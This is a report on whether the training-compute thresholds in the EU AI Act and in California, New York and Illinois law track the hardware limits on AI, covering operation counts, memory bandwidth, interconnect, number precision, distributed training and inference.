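# Do Training Compute Thresholds Track the Hardware Limits on AI Capabilities?

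## What is a training compute threshold, and why do regulators count operations?

A training compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. A developer that uses more operations than that to train an AI model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety plan. The European Union has set its threshold at 10^25 operations, which is ten trillion trillion. California, New York and Illinois have set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Legislators wanted a test that developers could apply to themselves before training began, and that would pick out the few models that might be able to cause harm on a very large scale.

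How good a test a compute threshold is depends partly on whether the operation count ranks models by capability, so that a model above the threshold can generally do more than one below it. It also depends on whether the count measures the input that is actually scarce. Developers can run short of things other than arithmetic. Chips also have to fetch data from memory and pass results to one another, and factories make only so much of the best memory. If one of these is the main limit, a regulator who counts operations might still get a decent ranking of models, but would learn little about what holds developers back.

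### Operations, chips and memory

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip (a processor designed to do many multiplications at once) with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. About 53,000 of them would need a week to reach the European threshold, and in practice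 it would take more, because real chips run well below their peak speed.

The operation count leaves out two other parts of the hardware that matter throughout this report. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory packaged beside the chip that holds the model and feeds the chip data. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips, which developers need because a large model does not fit on one chip.

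A language model first goes through pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at tasks, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

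The pretraining total follows from the size of the model and the amount of text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model does one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. That is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So, roughly:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and below the American ones. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the parameter count in the formula includes only those in use.) The formula doesn't include the hardware, so the total would have been about the same if Meta had trained the model on faster or slower chips.

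### The thresholds and their status

| Instrument | Line | What goes into the count | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | over 10^25 FLOP | Work meant to raise the model's capabilities before release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | over 10^26 operations | Operations "used" in training, with no further detail | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
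| US AI Diffusion Framework | over 10^26 operations | Operations used to train a closed model whose weights a company wants to export | Published January 2025, rescinded May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | over 10^26 operations | Original training run, fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | over 10^26 operations | Same as California | Signed in amended form March 2026, takes effect January 2027 |
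| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | over 10^26 operations | Same as California | Signed July 2026, takes effect in two stages, January 2027 and January 2028 |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as a model "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, quotes the definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Nobody can make that comparison before training, so the threshold serves as a proxy for it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced models.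 If the Commission agrees, the extra duties do not apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

Providers in this class must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that the Commission first proposed 10^22 and raised the figure after a public consultation.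 The Commission called training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but kept it as the best approach available.

The two US federal thresholds are gone. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it on taking office. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule, would have required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. The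 department announced its rescission in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

California, New York and Illinois have partly filled the gap. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition, as does the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same threshold for the Act as signed. In all three states, most of the heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for handling catastrophic risk, apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers above the compute threshold with less revenue must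 still publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as a first among the states.

The version of New York's law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. It also covered distillation, the practice of training a small model on the outputs of a large one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a distilled model counted as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on extracting the larger model's abilities. The amended definition has no such clause, so a small model that has much of a larger model's ability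 now falls outside the law unless its own training total passes 10^26 operations.

### What the count takes in and what it leaves out

The EU and the states differ on which computation counts toward their thresholds. The recital explaining the EU rule counts any activity meant to enhance the model before deployment, and it lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". That wording is broad enough to cover reinforcement learning, though the recital does not name it. The state laws name reinforcement learning and fine-tuning but not synthetic data. If a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP running one model to write training text for another, that computation alone would put the second model over the EU threshold, but California's statute does not plainly require counting it.

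Heim and Koessler wanted a narrower count than any of these, covering only pretraining. They gave three reasons. Scaling laws (the measured link between compute and performance) describe pretraining. Fine-tuning used little compute by comparison, usually around 1% as much and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. And downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so the compute would have to be measured again each time. But they also accepted that work after pretraining could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, which weakens their case for leaving it out. They were also writing before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. The legislators' wider count looks like the better choice now.

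The total can be approximate. The Commission accepts any method of estimation within a 30% margin of error, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and describes two. A provider can track how many chips ran and for how long, or calculate the total from the model's architecture, as in the formula above. A 30% error is small relative to the growth of training compute in the largest runs, which Heim and Koessler put at about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute grows by 30% in about ten weeks.

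None of these instruments imposes a duty based on the amount of inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European, British and revoked federal rules do not address it, and neither do the three state definitions. The states do ask large developers for regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, but only for models whose training compute exceeds the threshold. A developer with a model below the threshold can use any amount of computation to run it without coming closer to regulation, unless it feeds the output back into training.

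### The case for counting operations

The argument for the count starts from scaling laws. Loss is the error a model makes in predicting text, and when researchers plot it against training compute they get a remarkably regular curve, close to

loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. The OpenAI researchers who fitted early curves of this kind for language models in 2020 put b at about 0.05. On that figure, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. The whole distance between the European line and the American ones is then worth an 11% reduction in loss. That sounds like very little, but small, steady falls in loss have tended to go with large gains in what models can do. The curve also assumes that the developer scales the data and the number of parameters in sensible proportion. Ten times the operations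 on the same text would buy much less.

The link between loss and capability is less regular, according to the Institute for Law and AI's article. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, the smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and the ability then appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress until the answers are exactly right. The article argues that exact correctness often matters, as in a sum or a self-driving car. Either way, nobody can infer a particular dangerous ability from a particular number of operations. Defenders of compute thresholds need only the weaker claim that models trained with much more compute tend to be more capable overall.

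The rest of their case is practical, and I find it stronger than the statistical part.

A developer knows the model's size and the amount of data in advance, so it can estimate the total number of operations before training starts, when a regulator can still act on the estimate. Tests of a model's capabilities have to wait until the model exists. Outsiders can also check the figure, because the company that rents out the chips knows roughly how many ran and for how long, and can confirm it without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Since operations cost money, a high threshold leaves universities and small firms alone. Heim and Koessler add that evasion is self-defeating because, with a given architecture and training method, a developer who cuts operations to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model.

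Regulators deliberately leave hardware out of the count because they need one figure that developers can report whether they use Nvidia's chips or Google's, new chips or three-year-old ones. Heim and Koessler count both integer and floating-point operations, and the American definitions include both. The drawback of ignoring hardware is that two developers with the same total may have needed quite different amounts of memory, wiring and time.

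California's legislators wrote much of this reasoning into their statute. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. In doing so, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Any replacement for the operation count would have to do well on the same points.

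Neither defence treats the count as a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler call it an initial filter that should show regulators which models might be dangerous and make companies invest enough in understanding them. In their view, the safeguards a developer must apply should then depend on evaluations of the model itself, and regulators may impose precautions at the threshold as long as they can lift them once a model turns out to be harmless.

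A compute threshold needs some way to correct its mistakes. In the EU, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless and should be excluded, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below it. The US state definitions rely on the operation count alone. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

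### The case against

The best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), argues that a fixed threshold is likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Sara Hooker was then head of the research lab at Cohere, a company that builds language models. Her simplest objection is that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other figure. She accepts that larger models do some things worse, such as producing more toxic text and memorising private data, but researchers had found those effects in models trained with far less compute than either threshold.

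She points out that small models keep beating large ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for instance, easily outscored Falcon with 180 billion. The comparison is less damaging to compute thresholds than it looks, because the thresholds count operations rather than parameters. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's makers used about 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above the totals were roughly 7 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon has more than twenty times as many parameters, but its training used only about five times as much compute. Better data and training methods explain much of why Llama still scored higher with less compute.

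Hooker also warns that a loosely defined count invites gaming, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The Commission's later guidelines on estimation partly address this. Her point about prediction is harder to answer. If researchers cannot say which abilities will appear at which scale, nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

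Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the threshold's purpose. As a first filter, it can be crude and does not need to predict particular abilities. This fairly answers the complaint that some models above the threshold are harmless. It is a much weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter misses them entirely, and the defence holds only while such models are rare.

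The thresholds now cover many more models than they once did. When Hooker wrote in July 2024, no deployed model met the American threshold and only a handful met the European one. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP, according to Rijo. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more would probably cross that threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

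It is not obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it, but that cheaper computing brings smaller firms into scope, which is a reason to raise it. The AI Act obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology requires it. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. In California, the Department of Technology's recommendations will take effect only if the Legislature adopts them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

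## What limits a training run: arithmetic, memory or interconnect?

A developer can work out how many operations it will get from a cluster of chips by multiplying four quantities:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves on average. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10^14. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 30,000 H100s for 96 days. The European threshold takes a tenth as many chip-seconds, which is about 3,000 H100s for 96 days or 30,000 for under ten days.

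*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the growth of training compute, applies the same calculation to real clusters, assuming 40% utilisation and three and a half months of training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on roughly 24,000 A100s, which gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest models of 2024, such as xAI's Grok 3, used around 100,000 H100s, which gives perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP. These are outsiders' estimates, and the GPT-4 figure rests partly on rumour. At the same utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s passes the European threshold in about three days and the American one in about a month.

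The identity has no separate term for memory or for the links between chips. If chips sit idle waiting for data from memory or for another chip to finish its share, utilisation falls. So asking what limits a training run largely means asking why utilisation is around 40% rather than 90%.

The other way to calculate the total is the formula from the previous section, 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the parameters used for each token. This restriction matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts". Mixtral, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token.

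The two methods should agree, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a large hypothetical training run that can be used to check this. The cluster draws 10 gigawatts and has about 3.7 million Nvidia chips, with a combined peak of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Over 100 days at 30% utilisation, it would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^15) = 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP. Using all 72 trillion parameters in the formula would give a total 18 times too high.

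The operation count in the same example leaves out the memory the model needs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) points out that all the experts have to stay in memory, even though each token passes through only a few of them. Stored as 16-bit numbers, 72 trillion parameters fill 144 terabytes. An ordinary model with 4 trillion parameters, trained on the same text, would use the same number of operations but fill 8 terabytes.

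### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to tell whether arithmetic or memory sets the speed of a single chip. The chip has to read numbers from memory before it can multiply them, so its speed cannot exceed either of two ceilings:

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can read from memory. Operations per byte is a property of the task and measures how much arithmetic the chip does on each byte it reads.

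Patel and Singh give the H100 a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, a ratio of 296 operations per byte. A task that needs more operations per byte than this keeps the arithmetic units busy and is compute-bound, while one that needs fewer is memory-bound. At 100 operations per byte, the memory delivers enough data for only 335 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of the peak, and a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory bandwidth would finish no sooner.

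Pretraining consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and this is the kind of task that gets the most out of each byte. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which is 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes in 16-bit format. So

operations per byte ≈ 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n ÷ 3

As the matrix width n increases, the arithmetic in a matrix multiplication grows faster than the data. On an H100, the multiplication becomes compute-bound once n passes about 890, and the matrices in a large language model are several thousand numbers wide. At n = 8,000, the chip does about 2,700 operations per byte, nine times the ratio at which the multiplication becomes compute-bound.

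Pretraining can work on matrices this large because the developer has all the text in advance. The model processes thousands of tokens together, and the chip uses each parameter it reads from memory for all of them. A finished model writes text one token at a time. If it serves a single user, the chip multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers, performs about one operation per byte read from memory, and runs at roughly a third of one per cent of its peak.

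The n ÷ 3 figure is an upper bound because it assumes that the chip's small on-chip memory can hold both matrices, an assumption *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) notes in such calculations. Real chips multiply large matrices in blocks, but well-tuned matrix multiplication still reaches 80–90% of the H100's peak, according to Patel and Singh. Other parts of the model reach a smaller share. An optimised version of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others, reached about 35% on the same chip.

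*MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026), a set of simple equations for modelling machine-learning hardware, defines the binding limit as the one that would speed the system up most if relaxed. By that definition, arithmetic is the binding limit for most of the work that one chip does in pretraining.

### The gap between arithmetic and memory

Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory speed, which could in time have undone that result. Computer scientists have worried about this gap, known as the "memory wall", since the 1990s. Gholami and colleagues measured it over about 20 years of server hardware and found that every two years peak FLOP/s had grown 3.0 times, memory bandwidth 1.6 times and interconnect bandwidth 1.4 times. Over the whole period, that compounds to roughly 60,000 times for arithmetic, 100 times for memory and 30 times for interconnect.

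More recent data on Nvidia's chips agree closely. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted growth rates to the fastest chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers grew 68.7% a year and memory bandwidth 29.6%, or 2.8 and 1.7 times every two years. Part of the gain in arithmetic speed came from the specialised matrix units that Nvidia added in 2017.

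The picture since 2020 is a little different. Patel and Singh list the specifications of the main AI chips, from which the number of operations per byte that each one needs follows by division:

| Chip | Year | Peak, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Operations per byte needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 990 | 3.35 | 296 |
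| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7.37 | 313 |

From the A100 to the B200, arithmetic became 7.2 times faster and memory 4 times faster. Nearly all of that gap opened between the A100 and the H100. Nvidia's next chip, the H200, had the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 43% more memory bandwidth. Patel and Singh attribute this upgrade to the needs of running models. Four chips are too few to establish a trend, and the long-run rates may well return.

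The memory wall has had little effect on pretraining so far. By the n ÷ 3 rule, a matrix multiplication had to be about 470 wide to keep an A100 busy and has to be about 840 wide to keep a B200 busy. Frontier models use much wider matrices than either, so pretraining has lost some margin but is still not memory-bound. Gholami and colleagues say the problem is worst in serving models to users.

### The same count in different number formats

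The thresholds count operations regardless of their precision. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as one operation, the same as multiplying two 16-bit numbers, although the 8-bit multiplication needs less circuitry, memory and energy.

Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Google's Ironwood doubles exactly, from 2,307 trillion operations per second in 16-bit to 4,614 trillion in 8-bit, but Nvidia's B300, from 2025, is about three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit. The 30,000 H100s that took 96 days to reach 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 48 days in 8-bit, at the same utilisation. *Slowdown After 2028* likewise estimates 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the 2024 models if the developers trained in 16-bit, and about twice that if they trained in 8-bit.

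Using lower-precision numbers does not move pretraining towards the memory limit. The H100 needs twice as many operations per byte to reach its peak speed in 8-bit as in 16-bit, but each number takes half as many bytes, so matrix multiplication also performs twice as many operations per byte.

Developers cannot shorten the numbers indefinitely, because rounding errors build up and the model learns less well. In 2024 Gholami and colleagues described mixing 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic as a promising recent trend, but said that going much below 16 bits was difficult. At the end of that year the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model this way, on chips made to comply with US export rules.

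If an 8-bit run produces as good a model as a 16-bit run with the same number of operations, the operation count is an accurate guide to the models' relative capabilities but not to the hardware needed to train them, which differs by a factor of about two. A fixed threshold therefore takes fewer chips to reach each time developers learn to train with shorter numbers. Total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export controls, corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers, but none of the training thresholds includes such a correction.

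### Splitting a model across chips

Memory capacity is a second limit. Reddi gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit format, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs far more memory than the parameters alone, because the chip must also store the gradients (the direction in which to adjust each parameter), a running record of past adjustments, and intermediate results. Gholami and colleagues divide a chip's memory in bytes by six to get a rough upper bound on the number of parameters it can train, which is about 13 billion for a single H100.

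A developer who is short of memory can have the chip discard most intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Gholami and colleagues report that this cuts the memory needed by up to a factor of five and adds about 20% more computation. The extra operations don't improve the model's quality. A provider counts them if it estimates compute from chip-hours, but not if it estimates from the model's size and data. The difference falls within the European Commission's 30% margin of error, though providers must keep records of how they made the estimate, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes.

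Larger models need many chips, and developers divide the work among them in three ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication between chips, which must exchange partial results many times during every step. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers, and the groups pass intermediate results from one to the next. Data parallelism trains several complete copies of the model on different text, and the copies exchange gradients before each update so that they stay identical.

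Reddi gives the standard formula for the time that the exchange of gradients takes:

time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × M/B + 2 × (N − 1) × α

Here N is the number of chips, M is the number of bytes each chip has to share, B is the speed of its link and α is the fixed delay in sending a message. For large N, ignoring the delay, the time is about 2M/B.

Suppose a developer spreads each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model over eight chips. Each chip holds 17.5 gigabytes of gradients and exchanges them with its counterparts in the other copies. The exchange takes 0.7 seconds over a link of 50 gigabytes per second. If the chips must first calculate for five seconds and cannot do both at once, they spend about 12% of their time waiting. If the link were one-tenth as fast, they would wait for 7 seconds out of every 12. Both clusters would perform the same training FLOP, but the slower one would need about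 twice as many chip-hours.

An ordinary run can end up at about 40% of peak because its losses multiply. If the chips reach 60% of their peak while calculating, spend 80% of each step calculating, and the cluster is working 85% of the time, the run achieves 41% of peak. These numbers are illustrative, but each stands for a real source of loss. Software also contributes. AMD's MI300X chip has a marketed peak of 1,307 trillion FLOP/s, but Patel and Singh cite independent tests in which it achieved about 620, less than the H100, which has a lower marketed peak.

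The last of the three losses, time when the cluster is not working, grows with cluster size. When thousands of chips work in lockstep, one broken chip can stop all of them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, a deliberately harsh rate. With 150,000 chips, a chip fails every three and a half minutes. A conventional run spends 72% of its time on useful work, or 88% if it can continue with fewer chips while the broken ones are out. With 1.2 million chips, those figures fall to 27% and 58%.

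### Training across distant sites

Tight coupling is the main reason developers have put large training runs in a single data centre. If slow links between sites turned out to be good enough, interconnect would be a much weaker limit than it appears.

Epoch AI once expected interconnect to be a strong limit. Its *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* forecast that moving data between chips would hold back language models beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, unless developers greatly increased the batch, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates. Even that limit was 200 times the American threshold. The earlier 10-gigawatt example exceeds it by assuming a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. Epoch AI extrapolated that figure from smaller experiments, whereas DeepSeek's V3 model used at most 63 million.

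With a batch this large, the cluster would update the model only about once every five seconds. Epoch AI's hypothetical design spreads the cluster over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and allows a quarter of a second for each exchange of gradients. That requires 6 million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. But the network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has built a network like this, though Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

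Other researchers have tried to train models over slow links, mostly with methods that build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own full copy of the model for a number of steps, up to several hundred. The sites then exchange only the net changes in their parameters, update the shared model with the average and repeat the process. Exchanging once every 500 steps instead of after every step cuts the traffic 500-fold. A later version sends the changes a piece at a time so that the chips can keep calculating during the transfer, and the 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets each site keep training when another is slow or broken.

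*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In simulations with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the conventional one. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, and conventionally trained models averaged 64.4%.

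In one experiment, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model several times with a fixed budget of operations and text, and simulated extra chips at distant sites becoming available for half of the operations. When the extra chips doubled the size of the cluster, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the original time, the shortest time the added chips could allow. The conventional method took 102%, because the slow links cancelled the gain from the extra chips. The finished models all scored about the same because they were trained with the same number of operations, so the links affected only how long training took.

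One reason for caution is that the largest run for which the team gives full figures, 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, comes to 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/300 of the European threshold. Another is that, in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) criticized earlier work for mostly comparing the models' error in predicting text and paying little attention to benchmarks, especially after fine-tuning. The 2026 results partly address this, since they include benchmarks for text and images.

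There is also evidence that training across sites joined by slow links wastes compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws on an earlier study of DiLoCo to estimate that going from one site to eight harms a model as much as training it with 1.5 times less compute. Extrapolated naively to 10,000 sites, the penalty would be sixfold. The Google benchmarks may not contradict this estimate. Under the scaling law in the previous section, 1.5 times less compute raises the model's error by only about 2%, which would be hard to detect in a benchmark average that moves by half a point or more between runs. If the estimate is right, a model trained across eight sites with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would be about as good as one trained at a single site with 10^26, so its FLOP count would overstate its capabilities.

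Researchers are still trying to reduce the traffic further. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets sites agree only approximately at each exchange, which raises utilisation but can make training less stable. In *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), a simulation of training over long-distance fibre, a tiny model trained to completion needed about 5 bits per value sent, instead of the usual 16, and could miss 2% of exchanges. For a language model with 70 million parameters, 1 bit was enough early in training. Nobody has yet measured what a large model needs late in training, when small errors matter more.

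These methods relax the communication requirements only between complete copies of the model. Inside each site, the chips that share one copy still exchange partial results constantly over fast connections. Researchers have also split single models across the internet. Widening a model makes this easier, because traffic between layers grows in proportion to the width while arithmetic grows with its square. But the models trained this way have had around 8 billion parameters. For a frontier model, interconnect is still a limit within each site. More spending or better algorithms can relieve most of the constraint between sites.

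Epoch AI judged that bandwidth was unlikely to limit projects that pool computers over the internet, and that the obstacle would be gathering enough chips. At the end of 2025, the largest models trained this way had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than frontier models. The biggest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, was running at an effective 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that speed it would reach the EU threshold in about four months, so a pooled run of that size is already close to practical.

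Training is harder to regulate when it is spread across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large single sites suit governance because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Spreading out training weakens a rule about facilities more than a threshold on total operations. Harned explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the cluster-reporting rule in President Biden's revoked order applied to a single data centre with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. A developer with four sites of 30,000 H100s each, joined by links as slow as those in Google's test, would have had no cluster to report, though the total number of operations would have been the same as at a single site.

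### How far the count follows the limits

In pretraining, the compute count tracks the hardware limits fairly well because it records the operations that the chips completed. Slow memory, slow links and broken chips all reduce the number of operations a cluster completes in a given time, and pretraining with fewer operations produces a weaker model. A regulator can therefore rank pretrained models by compute without knowing which limit held each developer back.

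The errors described so far are small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Recomputing intermediate results adds about 20%, training across eight sites adds perhaps 50%, and the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic changes the hardware needed by a factor of two. Leaving out the memory that a mixture-of-experts model occupies is a larger omission, since this can differ many times over between models with the same operation count.

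The FLOP count is a poor guide to a developer's resources. A 10^26 FLOP run might use 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, 60,000 at 20%, or a cluster ten times larger that finishes in ten days and could immediately repeat the run. A regulator who wants to know how soon a company could train a much larger model also needs the number of chips and their utilisation.

Even the ranking depends on most of the work being compute-bound. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, and an operation used for that counts the same under the state laws as a compute-bound one, although it occupies the chip for far longer.

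## What limits a model once it is running?

A language model reads text much faster than it writes it. When a model runs, it first processes all the tokens in the prompt together, a phase called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, finishing each one before starting the next, a phase called decode. Each token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic in both phases, but decode is slower because the chip has to access memory more often per token.

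Prefill resembles pretraining in that the chip uses each parameter it reads for many tokens. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often compute-bound. During decode, the chip reads all the active parameters again for each token it produces. The arithmetic on each parameter takes almost no time, so the chip mostly waits for memory.

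Reddi calculates the gap between the speeds of processing a prompt and generating an answer for a model with 70 billion parameters in 16-bit format, split across two H100s. Running at half their peak speed, the chips process a 512-token prompt in about 72 milliseconds, or about 7,000 tokens a second. Each token of the answer then takes about 21 milliseconds, or about 48 tokens a second.

### One user on one chip

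The calculation is easy to follow on a single chip. Suppose the developer stores the 70 billion parameters at one byte each, so that the model takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on one H100. The chip reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second and must read the whole model for each token:

tokens per second ≤ (3.35 × 10^12) ÷ (70 × 10^9) ≈ 48

Each token takes 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10^11 operations, so the chip performs about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is 0.7% of its 16-bit peak. (For parameters in 16-bit format, the share is the third of one per cent given earlier.)

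In pretraining at 40% utilisation, the same chip performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which adds about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP to a developer's total each hour. An hour of generating text for one user adds about 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP, some 60 times less. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that passes the European threshold in three days of pretraining would need nearly six months to perform as many operations with each chip generating text for one user, even though the cluster would be occupied the whole time.

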